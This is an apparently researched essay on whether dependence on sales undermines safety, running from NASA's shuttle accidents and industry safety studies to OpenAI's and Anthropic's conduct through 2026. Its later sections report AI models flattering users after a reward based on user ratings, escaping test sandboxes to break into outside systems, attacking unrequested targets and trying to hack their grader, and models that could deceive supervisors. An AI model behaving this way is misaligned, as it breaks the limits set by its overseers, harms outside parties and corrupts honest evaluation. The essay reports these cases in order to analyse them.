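The commission also investigated a rumour that officials had wanted the crew in orbit for a live link to the president's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the launch decision denied under oath that outsiders had applied any pressure, and investigators found no evidence of it. The commission instead blamed the country's dependence on a single launch vehicle, which it said had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" (quoted in NASA's formal reply, *Implementation of the Recommendations*).

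That pressure left little time to learn from previous flights. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, staff finished inspecting the previous flight's boosters and found more O-ring erosion. People on the January call also missed a pattern in the older data because they mainly discussed the flights with damaged seals. The commission found damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, but on every colder launch.

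### Vaughan's objection

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the Marshall managers believed the launch was safe and followed NASA's rules in approving it. She rejected the simpler explanation that they knew it was dangerous and took the risk to protect the schedule. They had already postponed this flight several times, which people ready to sacrifice safety to the schedule are unlikely to have done. They also demanded numerical proof from Thiokol's engineers, as they always did, and the engineers did not have it.

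Vaughan's explanation is the "normalization of deviance". Engineers first saw O-ring erosion as a departure from the design. When the Shuttle returned safely, they analysed the damage and decided that a little erosion was tolerable. The next, slightly worse case then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises Vaughan's view that the culture responsible combined "production pressures" with obedience to hierarchy and rules.

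Vaughan therefore accepts that the schedule mattered, but thinks it did so mainly by shaping what everyone considered normal, years before the launch. If that is right, more honest managers in the same jobs would probably have made the same decision. Her account is less persuasive about the call itself. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA usually expected a contractor to prove that it was safe. It is hard to see why the burden of proof would have shifted if NASA had had no reason to avoid a delay.

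### Columbia and the countdown to February 2004

Columbia is a cleaner test than Challenger because President Reagan had taken the Shuttle out of the commercial satellite business in 1986. Foam from the external fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch on 16 January 2003, and the damaged wing failed when the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February.

By then NASA was working to a deadline its funders had set. The International Space Station had run billions of dollars over budget, and in November 2001 an outside task force under Thomas Young, a former aerospace executive, criticised how NASA managed the station. The Bush administration wanted proof that NASA could complete a reduced version on time and within budget. NASA planned to launch the last major American piece, a connecting module called Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a hostile critic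 of the administration, called the demand an ultimatum.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline "an artificial requirement". Its evidence included a screen saver, distributed to managers, that counted down to 19 February 2004. At a press conference reported by SpaceRef, one board member said there was a line between raising morale and subtly adding pressure. The board found that the schedule had no slack left by December 2002.

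The board also studied how managers had handled an earlier foam strike, on one of Atlantis's boosters in October 2002. Managers did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to deal with it before flying again. They asked for an explanation but let the due date slip until after Columbia's planned return. On 31 October a readiness review cleared the next Shuttle to fly. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired its mission management team, wrote in an email that the reasoning behind that clearance had been "lousy". Engineers asked for photographs of Columbia's wing but did not get them.

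The board judged that the deadline had influenced many decisions before the launch and may have subtly affected how managers treated both foam strikes, though none of these documents contains an order to ignore foam because of it. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Gehman as saying that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker had reported a lot of it. Vaughan, who wrote most of one chapter of the board's report, saw the same normalisation as in the Challenger accident, with foam in place of O-rings.

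NASA was under pressure even though it did not depend on product revenue. It relied on a few officials who doubted its competence, and the easiest evidence for them to check was whether it met its schedule.

### An authority that did not own the schedule

The managers responsible for the Shuttle's budget and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. When Columbia launched, more than 3,000 waivers covered parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

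The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The board modelled it partly on the naval reactor programme that Rickover had founded. The proposal is also close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put work that is hard to measure into a separate job. Under such a system, people who did not need the next launch to go ahead would have decided whether the October 2002 strike was an anomaly.

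NASA set up a version of this authority, and the Shuttle flew its remaining 22 missions without another loss. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its external tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because a delay would have squeezed later flights into less time before the Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely. The officials did not depend on the Shuttle programme for their budgets, but they still worked for Griffin, who wanted to keep to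 the timetable. They did, however, force him to decide openly and give his reasons.

### Do airlines crash more when profits fall?

NASA's record cannot show how much danger comes from depending on sales, because NASA mostly didn't depend on them. Airlines provide better evidence because they depend on sales and publish their finances, and officials record their accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year. Using the earlier year avoids confusing a crash caused by low profits with low profits caused by a crash. The study used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events and in which

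expected accidents = departures × exp(β × margin + other factors).

The other factors included the length of flights and the airline's experience. Rose estimated β at −0.969, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. With 200,000 departures a year, that airline would have about one fewer accident every 20 years.

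Some managers may be good at both profits and safety. To test whether this explained the link between the two, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the effect became larger. The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and Rose found no clear effect among the six largest airlines.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University revisited the question in a 2013 paper, using data on 133 American airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. Earlier research had mostly tested whether safety rises or falls steadily with profit, with conflicting results. Madsen instead measured how far each airline was from its profit target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close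 to its target, and that the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that it deviated in either direction. A manager who might just reach a target has more reason to cut corners than one who is far above or below it.

This pattern could explain the earlier disagreement. Higher profits will appear to improve safety if most airlines in a sample are at or above their targets, and to harm it if most are at or below them. Madsen's results still conflict with Rose's for airlines in deep financial trouble, which should be especially dangerous by Rose's estimate and fairly safe by Madsen's. The two studies cover largely different periods, so both could be right.

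Madsen inferred each airline's profit target from its recent performance, which is a weakness because managers may have been aiming at something else. The accidents in the study also ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen told The Daily Universe that the effects were "statistically meaningful, but still very small".

### Injuries at work

Workplace injuries are much more common than air crashes, so researchers can measure their causes more precisely. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched 2002 to 2009 injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that injuries caused the debt.

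Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so the study also examined three changes in companies' cash that were unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2008 companies with debts falling due struggled to refinance them. Throughout the period, oil prices changed how much cash oil companies could give to their other businesses. In all three cases, more cash went with fewer injuries. A typical increase in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%.

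Each test has flaws. The companies compared in the 2008 test were already on different paths, and the oil test covered only 19 companies. But a single flaw is unlikely to explain the same result in all three. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies short of cash cut safety spending early because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to demonstrate.

A company with plenty of cash can also be desperate to meet a profit forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined companies that exactly met stock analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. These companies are the most likely to have strained to meet the forecast. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.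 In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the injury rate at these companies roughly 12% above that of others. Injuries were higher where staff produced more per person or the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

The study's main weakness is that it measures pressure by whether a company met its forecast. It therefore counts a company that strained and still missed its forecast as unpressured, and one that met its forecast by luck as pressured. A rush of orders could also raise both profits and injuries without anyone trying to meet a forecast.

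Buyouts of listed companies are useful evidence of what happens when the forecasts disappear. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially, and stayed lower, after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the drop at 11% to 15%. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no such fall when the company had already been private, and linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. The companies still depended on sales as much as before, and buyouts usually add debt, which should have made safety worse. The new owners may also have wanted a clean record before selling the company on.

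All the workplace studies are limited because most injuries are sprains, cuts and falls, which a company can reduce while the risk of a disaster grows. An inquiry into the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery found that the company had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that the plant itself was safe.

### Sales, shortages and targets

These studies mostly measure the effects of being short of money or chasing a target, though they are often cited as evidence that commerce endangers people. In them, profitable companies with no forecast to meet do fairly well on safety. The reactors Hausman studied fit the same pattern, since they became more dependent on sales without becoming measurably less safe.

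The clearest evidence that sales themselves can make work less safe comes from American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied how mine safety responds to world metal prices, which no single mine controls. When the price of its metal rises, a mine has more money for safety equipment, but it also loses more money for each hour of output given up to training or repairs. The second effect was stronger. A 1% rise in price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety rules.

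Charles and colleagues then separated the two effects by looking at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of copper rises, a company's gold mine may receive some of the extra cash, but an hour of lost gold production costs no more than before. Injuries fell at these sister mines. Extra money seems to make work safer when it comes without added pressure to produce. This is the best support in this research for the idea behind insulation.

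An AI lab that has just raised several billion dollars from investors is in much the same position as the gold mine. It can afford safety work, and no customer is waiting. That changes as the money runs down. Suppose the lab has enough for 36 months and needs nine months to raise more, so it must have something impressive to show by month 27. A six-month safety review that begins in month 3 wouldn't have to delay anything investors will see, but one that begins in month 24 would push the demonstration back to month 30. The lab would then be short of money and trying to meet a target at the same time, as NASA was before both accidents. If Madsen's pattern holds for AI labs, the lab would be most tempted to skip the review when the demonstration was nearly ready.

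Investors can also make companies less safe by intervening. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workers' safety declined when companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. Most AI start-ups rely more on shareholders than on lenders, but shareholders who control the next round of funding could demand similar cuts.

A funder can also push a company to be safer. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries at companies with a lot of government business, which they attributed to agencies restricting bids from contractors with poor safety records. An AI lab's investors could likewise make their next payment depend on safety as well as progress, though they would have no figure as simple as an injury rate to check.

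## OpenAI and Anthropic: two safety-minded labs that came to depend on sales

OpenAI started out with money coming in and nobody pressing it for output. Within eight years it was selling one of the most widely used products in the world. We can compare the two periods only roughly, because OpenAI's technology also became far more powerful over that time.

### OpenAI before it had customers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in December 2015. They promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

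OpenAI's founders were racing Google before they had anything to sell. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing, and that donors would never give that much. In March 2019 they created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, citing the cost of computing and of hiring scarce researchers. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in June 2020 OpenAI ended its insulation from product revenue by selling access to its models.

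OpenAI's conduct before it sold products was mixed. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages until November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse along the way. No customers were waiting for the model, so the delay didn't hurt sales. But in February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao, who had interviewed nearly three dozen people for MIT Technology Review, described an organisation preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. Microsoft had already invested, so investors may have had some influence, but customers can't have, because OpenAI didn't release its first commercial product until four months later.

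### A board that could not make its decision stick

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

The board of OpenAI's original nonprofit still controlled the company. Most directors held no shares, so that they could put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

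There is little evidence that safety lost to commerce in the dispute, though it is often described that way. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence of the limits on the board's power. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not sustain the dismissal when the staff's wealth depended on the company and a partner was ready to employ them all.

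Commercial success explains only part of this weakness. OpenAI had kept the board from its years as a nonprofit. The directors learned of a major launch from social media, so they evidently relied on managers to tell them what was happening. The board could not reliably learn of a danger or make the lab respond, and nothing suggests that it would have done better in 2017.

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. It had argued that investors providing this much money wanted ordinary shares, and the new structure gave them shares with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation still appoints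 the company's directors, who must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can stop a release. These written protections are stronger than those the board had in 2023, but they still depend on directors being able to defy staff and investors.

### Did products wear down safety?

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing time. Sutskever, who co-led the team, had left a few days earlier and soon founded Safe Superintelligence.

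Leike's complaint about computing time is the easier part to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that. Like most research leaders, Leike wanted more for his own team, but he gave up his job to make the complaint. He then joined Anthropic, which also sells its models, so he evidently did not think selling products made careful work impossible.

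Vox reported the same month that OpenAI had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The threat had little to do with customers, since even a lab with no revenue could make it if it paid its staff in shares.

Several reports suggested that OpenAI was testing models for less time before release. It had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before selling it in March 2023. According to the Washington Post, staff had to fit the main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week in 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing.

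OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had not cut corners. Both claims could be true. A new model that closely resembles an old one also needs less testing, so the length of testing is a poor measure of care. But automated tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and the tester had said of GPT-4 that some faults take time to find. The reports also attributed the haste to competition. A lab with no customers could also have shortened its tests if it wanted to be first.

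The best evidence that sales can make a model worse comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and users soon found that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In two published explanations, it said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

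OpenAI also explained why its tests had missed the problem. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The standard measurements looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but managers trusted the numbers and launched the update. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of failure. Clicks were easier to count than honest advice, so rewarding them made the AI model less honest. A lab without users would have had no clicks to reward, but it could have made the same mistake with whatever scores it used instead, as Bell Labs did when it counted Schön's papers.

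Customers could also be attached to the fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some complained for practical reasons, while others missed the old model's warmth.

### What users found, and what they couldn't

Users discovered the sycophancy within days, and OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment relies on cases like this. OpenAI argues that no lab can foresee how people will use or abuse a model, and that gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

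Wide use can reveal rare faults that testing would probably miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about three million for a 95% chance. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Somebody still has to recognise these cases, and the advice may hurt someone before they do.

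Wide use has taught developers things they probably couldn't have learned otherwise. Before OpenAI sold its early models, it worried mostly about political disinformation. In 2022 it reported that the misuse it had found included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress could weaken during very long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that clearly suggested suicidal plans or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people.

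Some dangers exist only because a company releases its model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected them because it could see how customers used its service, but if it had not offered the model to the public, the hackers would have had to steal it. Such cases are evidence for iterative deployment only if they help labs make later, more capable models harder to abuse.

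The worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not in public use. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a group of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

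Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a mistaken setting in an outside testing environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In all these tests the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions.

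Ordinary use, even by a hundred million customers, would probably not have revealed these faults, because the models misbehaved while working on difficult hacking tests. Keeping the models from the public would not have protected Hugging Face either. Iterative deployment works best for faults that show up in ordinary use and do limited damage each time.

David Robinson, who led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned over this in the autumn. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked for more capable models. Robinson said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and wanted it to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making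 sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

### Anthropic's argument for selling

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving over concerns that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

At first Anthropic relied on investors' money and behaved much as supporters of insulation would hope. It trained the first version of its Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. ChatGPT came out later that year and became the market leader. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when withholding it would no longer have slowed the field.

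Anthropic has since argued that sales make safety research possible. Its researchers need the most capable models because weaker ones may not have the faults that matter. Amodei compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. The most capable models cost billions of dollars to build, and customers provide much of that money. The company also says commercial success gives it more influence over laws and other companies' behavior.

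The argument about influence is more unusual. Amodei (2026) called it a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei has a large stake in believing this account, and he offered no figures. His argument also depends mainly on competition for researchers, though he wrote that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A well-funded lab with no products could put the same pressure on its rivals if enough good researchers wanted to work there. Sales matter to the argument mainly because they pay for a lab that such researchers want to join.

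Amodei conceded that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is the main weakness in Anthropic's position, and in February 2026 it led the company to change its best-known promise.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. It removed that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quoted the company's warning that "the developers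 with the weakest protections would set the pace".

An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose that whichever of two labs first builds a very powerful model determines the outcome. The careful lab's model would cause a disaster 2% of the time and the careless lab's 10%. If the careful lab has a 60% chance of getting there first, the overall risk is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

If the careful lab pauses and its chance falls to 30%, the overall risk rises to 7.6%, which is Anthropic's point. But the careless lab may have been careless partly because it had a strong rival. If it takes more care once that rival drops back, and its risk falls to 6%, the overall risk is 4.8% and pausing was the better choice. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but Amodei's admission that leading speeds up the field is a reason to take the second case seriously.

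Sales don't appear in this reasoning. A lab with no revenue but the same beliefs about its rivals would have had the same reason to drop the promise. Sales could still have mattered, because a pause costs a company more when its customers can leave, and a growing business gives it a motive to believe arguments against pausing. The policy change is therefore clear evidence of pressure to race but only weak evidence of pressure from product sales.

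Anthropic continued to defend the change. In June 2026 it said a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It wanted several well-funded labs to agree on rules for starting, ending and supervising a pause.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, listed the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver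 Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signatories, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

The organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did drop the commitment, but the signatories' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair in this case, since it announced the change in a blog post. The charge about investors describes a real conflict of interest. A company that asks the public to buy its shares has to explain why it will grow, and AI that speeds up its own research is an obvious explanation.

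The number of signatures is weak evidence that the charges are right. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", and some of them object more to one company gathering power than to the danger of its models. They acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singled out Anthropic for the gap between its reputation and its conduct. That is a different complaint from saying its models are more dangerous than other companies'.

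Amodei's remarks and writing over the next two weeks amount to a reply. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that, after the listing, he said speed and safety need not conflict and promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. On 30 November he wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also argued a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. That position answers the charge about lobbying only as far as future lobbying is concerned.

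### The slowdown of autumn 2026

The two companies' actions that year are better evidence than their statements about themselves. Between August and November, both reported slowing their work for safety reasons.

| Reported in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| August | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
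| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a closed environment |
| About 1 October | OpenAI | Shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra could carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous abilities, had promised a pause in development at that point, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.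 New monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitored. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

Anthropic's pause is harder to interpret. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had lasted several weeks (Nolan, 2026) and so was probably already under way when the company made that claim. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This move is direct evidence that the company put safety ahead of products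 when both needed the same people.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, although both depended heavily on sales. Their written policies were a poor guide to what they did, since OpenAI still had a commitment to pause but Anthropic had dropped its own in February. By contrast, Hanford's managers had no sales to lose and released radioactive iodine on purpose.

The pauses also have less flattering explanations. Most came after accidents or failed tests, when the danger was hard to ignore. NASA also stopped flying the Shuttle after it lost Challenger. AI companies, like the owners of commercial reactors, also have a financial reason to fix some faults, because few businesses would want to buy a model that breaks into other people's computers. That incentive protects the public only from dangers that customers or the press would notice.

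Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain away. Lotz reported that the company wanted time to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

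Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the price had fallen the week before and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise is a small counterexample to the idea that shareholders always want speed.

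Both chief executives also asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei did so in September, and Altman and Musk later backed him (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A rule that bound every lab would suit companies that sell, because none of them would lose customers by obeying it, and it would also suit the companies already ahead.

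Altman also delayed OpenAI's share listing, ruling it out for 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given what safety would require. Anthropic chose to go public and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Bernstein's evidence that a company's own research suffers after it goes public suggests that waiting could help. But OpenAI remained just as dependent on customers, and a company can have unstated financial reasons for delaying a listing.

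Critics thought these measures far too small. Alongside its six-week delay, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that these pauses would add up to 84 days over six generations of models. Amodei wanted the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bring the total to 360 to 540 days, but he would not have Anthropic adopt it alone. Häggström answered that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

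Outsiders also could do little to check how much either company had slowed. Ajeya Cotra helped METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Hugging Face incident. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that both companies had reported slowing some training but argued that their safety claims were too vague to verify or disprove. She wanted companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which could help if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

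### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Others discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use and selling only products built with their help. Staff who knew what release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

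The sources were anonymous, and people alarmed by a model are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. But neither company dismissed the problem. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The Hugging Face incident supports that answer. A model that no customer can reach can still attack outsiders, deceive the staff who supervise it or help build a more dangerous successor. Keeping the model internal does help, because criminals can't rent it and the lab isn't under pressure to have that particular model ready by a launch date.

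A company that hid its best models would be more like Bell Labs than like OpenAI in 2016. Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs research they never saw, and this company would also depend on sales. If a rival's public products improved, managers would want to use the hidden model to catch up, and they could shorten its safety tests without customers knowing. The model would be useful to the company mainly for speeding up research, so the company would still feel pressure to race even if it had no need to release the model.

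Customers would meanwhile lose what little power they had over the most dangerous systems. They could still complain or switch to another company's model, but only in response to a weaker product. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days, might persist for months in a model used only by a few thousand employees, some of whom would have reasons to keep quiet.

A company could avoid some of these problems by giving outside evaluators the same access to its hidden models as to the ones it sells, and by letting them publish their findings before it uses a new model for research. Without measures like these, it would have the financial pressures of a company with products, while the public would see barely more of its most dangerous work than it would at a lab with no products.

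## Google DeepMind and DeepSeek: AI labs paid for by a parent company

OpenAI paid for its computing with money from investors and then from customers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and solved the same funding problem by selling the lab to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. For most of the next decade, Google paid for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits, much as AT&T had paid for Bell Labs out of its telephone revenue.

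### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, so the founders could ask for more than money. Hassabis later said Google had agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work. Google also promised an ethics board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a separate contract would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Google never named the board's members, so outsiders could not check whether the board did anything.

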